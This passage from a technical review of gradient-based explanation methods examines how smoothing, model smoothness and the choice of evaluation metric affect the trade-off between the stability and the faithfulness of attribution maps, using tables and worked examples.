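Subhash and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues for the finding that smoothing explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, and Yeh and colleagues for the conditions under which smoothing improves it. A paper that reports only one smoothing radius cannot show whether that radius is above or below the one that minimizes infidelity. Plotting both scores against the radius would show this, provided that the perturbations used to measure infidelity stay the same at every radius.

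### How smooth the model already is

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) treat smoothing as a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation and keeps slow variation. For a wave $\sin(\omega x)$, smoothing with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the gradient by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, so the gradient shrinks much more at higher frequencies.

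For example, the gradient of $f(x) = \sin x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ at $x = 0$ is 2. Each term contributes 1, even though the second term moves the output by at most 0.01. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 multiplies the first contribution by 0.995 and removes practically all of the second. Whether this makes the map less faithful depends on whether the user cares about tiny changes in the input or larger ones.

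Mehrpanah and colleagues count the loss as a reduction in faithfulness. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original model and the smoothed one, summed over the data. The simple gradient has a gap of zero by definition. As a practical substitute for the gap, they use the difference between a map's average spatial frequency and the simple gradient's. Average spatial frequency is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones.

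They trained ordinary ReLU networks and networks with a smooth version of the ReLU on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The table gives each map's average frequency, with the estimated gap in brackets, both in the paper's units.

| Method | ReLU network | Smooth network |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) |
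| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) |

SmoothGrad's gap is about 20 times as large on the ReLU network as on the smooth one, because there is much more rapid variation to remove. The simple gradient of the smooth network is less grainy than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it has no gap. Making the model smoother can therefore produce smoother maps without a gap. However, these maps explain a different network, so they don't help someone who has to explain the original one.

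The pattern was similar for pretrained ImageNet networks. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer. These networks differ in many ways, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the transformer's architecture mattered more than its smooth activation function.

The frequency difference is a limited measure of faithfulness. Moving the bright region of a map to another part of the image leaves the frequencies essentially unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this as an advantage, but it means a map highlighting the wrong object could have a frequency difference close to zero. The measure also describes the graininess of a single map, which is related to but different from the map's stability between inputs.

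Yeh and colleagues give a separate argument that a smoother model helps both properties. If the norm of the Hessian never exceeds $L$, the earlier Lipschitz bound limits the simple gradient's max-sensitivity to $Lr$. They show that $L$ also limits its infidelity:

$$\text{INFD} \le \tfrac{L^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4.$$

Lowering $L$ lowers both limits. They suggest doing this with adversarial training, because the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on the gradient and the Hessian. This part of the argument is weaker, since reducing the adversarial loss does not necessarily reduce an upper bound on it.

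Their experiment gives some support. On MNIST, the infidelity of the gradient multiplied by the input was 2.42 for an ordinary network and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one, and Square's fell from 0.46 to 0.06. But infidelity is in squared units of the output, so a flatter model will have lower values even if its maps are no better. If every change in output shrank to a third, every infidelity would fall to a ninth. Infidelity fell by factors of roughly 5 to 9 for the eight methods tested, so a flatter output could account for most of the improvement.

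Smoothing also made little difference on the adversarially trained network, where the gradient's infidelity was already low. It reduced infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35, compared with 2.42 to 1.88 on the ordinary network.

### Which test of faithfulness

Kiourti and colleagues found signs of a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness much as Sensitivity-n does, by removing random features and correlating their scores with the drop in the model's output. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by their OSR score but had the lowest correlation, below those of Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, which were both less stable. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether these results reflect a general trade-off.

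Another explanation is that the correlation tests contributions, while SmoothGrad normally returns slopes. In the earlier example with two investments, the gradient map is accurate and unsmoothed, but its correlation with the drops in the prediction is −1 if the evaluator removes one investment at a time. Multiplying the SmoothGrad map by the distance from the baseline before computing the correlation would make the comparison fairer.

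Other tests can favour smooth maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, the evaluator deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the model's decisions. The changes often improved the ROAR score anyway, and Song and colleagues traced this to a bias in ROAR towards blurry maps.

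SmoothGrad evaluates the model on each noisy copy of the input, so it can add information. But if its maps are also blurrier, a better ROAR score could come from either the added information or the blur. Applying an ordinary blur to the original map and comparing its score with SmoothGrad's would help to distinguish the two effects.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They compare infidelity with two tests for explanations that select a few important features:

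- Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.

Suppose a model gives the review "fun, not boring" a 95% probability of being positive. The probability is 60% for "fun" alone, 10% for "not" alone, 90% for "not boring" and 60% for "fun, boring". One explanation selects "fun" and another selects "not".

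| Selected word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "fun" | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.85 | 0.35 |

"Fun" is more faithful than "not" by sufficiency but less faithful by comprehensiveness. Neither result is a measurement error, because "fun" supports a positive prediction by itself but is largely unnecessary when the other two words are present.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that evaluators must decide this based on how people will use the explanation. They prove that opposite rankings exist but do not show how often real explanations produce them.

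Making an attribution map more stable can reduce its faithfulness by one test and not by another. Suppose that removing three features one at a time lowers the output by 10, 8 and 0, and a map gives exactly those scores. A stabilising method moves every score halfway towards the average, giving 8, 7 and 3. The mean squared error between the scores and the effects of single removals rises from 0 to 4.7. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top two features do not change, because the same two features still rank highest.

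*DeepFaith* (2025) takes a more optimistic view. It combines several faithfulness metrics in one formula and derives an objective whose solution is an explanation that is optimal for all of them. It then trains a network to produce such explanations in a single pass, using filtered maps from existing methods as training examples.

Two metrics can rank imperfect explanations differently and still have the same optimum, so this result does not necessarily contradict Shanklin and colleagues. But metrics can share an optimum only if they and their perturbations are compatible. For example, for $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at (3, 2), the only optimal map when features are removed one at a time is (2, 3), but its infidelity is 36 when both features are removed together.

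### Optimising a chosen balance

Smoothing controls the balance between stability and faithfulness indirectly, through the amount of noise. An alternative is to decide how much each property matters and search for the map that best fits those priorities. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats such properties as in tension and considers which ones different tasks require.

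The simplest version adds a penalty for instability to the error. Suppose two neighbouring inputs lie on opposite sides of a kink, where the true slopes are 0 and 1. The method chooses scores $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$(a-0)^2 + (b-1)^2 + \lambda\,(b-a)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of stability. The best scores differ by $1/(1+2\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Scores | Difference | Squared error |
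|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Greater stability reduces faithfulness from the start here, because the true slopes are known and any change to them is an error. But the first gains in stability add less error than later ones. Halving the difference between the scores adds 0.125 to the error, while removing the remaining half adds another 0.375.

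The training penalty in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks changes the prediction along with the explanation, so it lowers accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness to the model.

The meaning of $\lambda$ depends on the units. In most models, infidelity is in squared units of the output and the distance between maps is not, so multiplying a feature by ten changes the balance between them even if $\lambda$ stays the same. A limit on the error is easier to interpret than $\lambda$. With a limit of 0.125 in the example, the most stable choice is 0.25 and 0.75, and a user can decide whether an error of 0.25 in each slope is acceptable.
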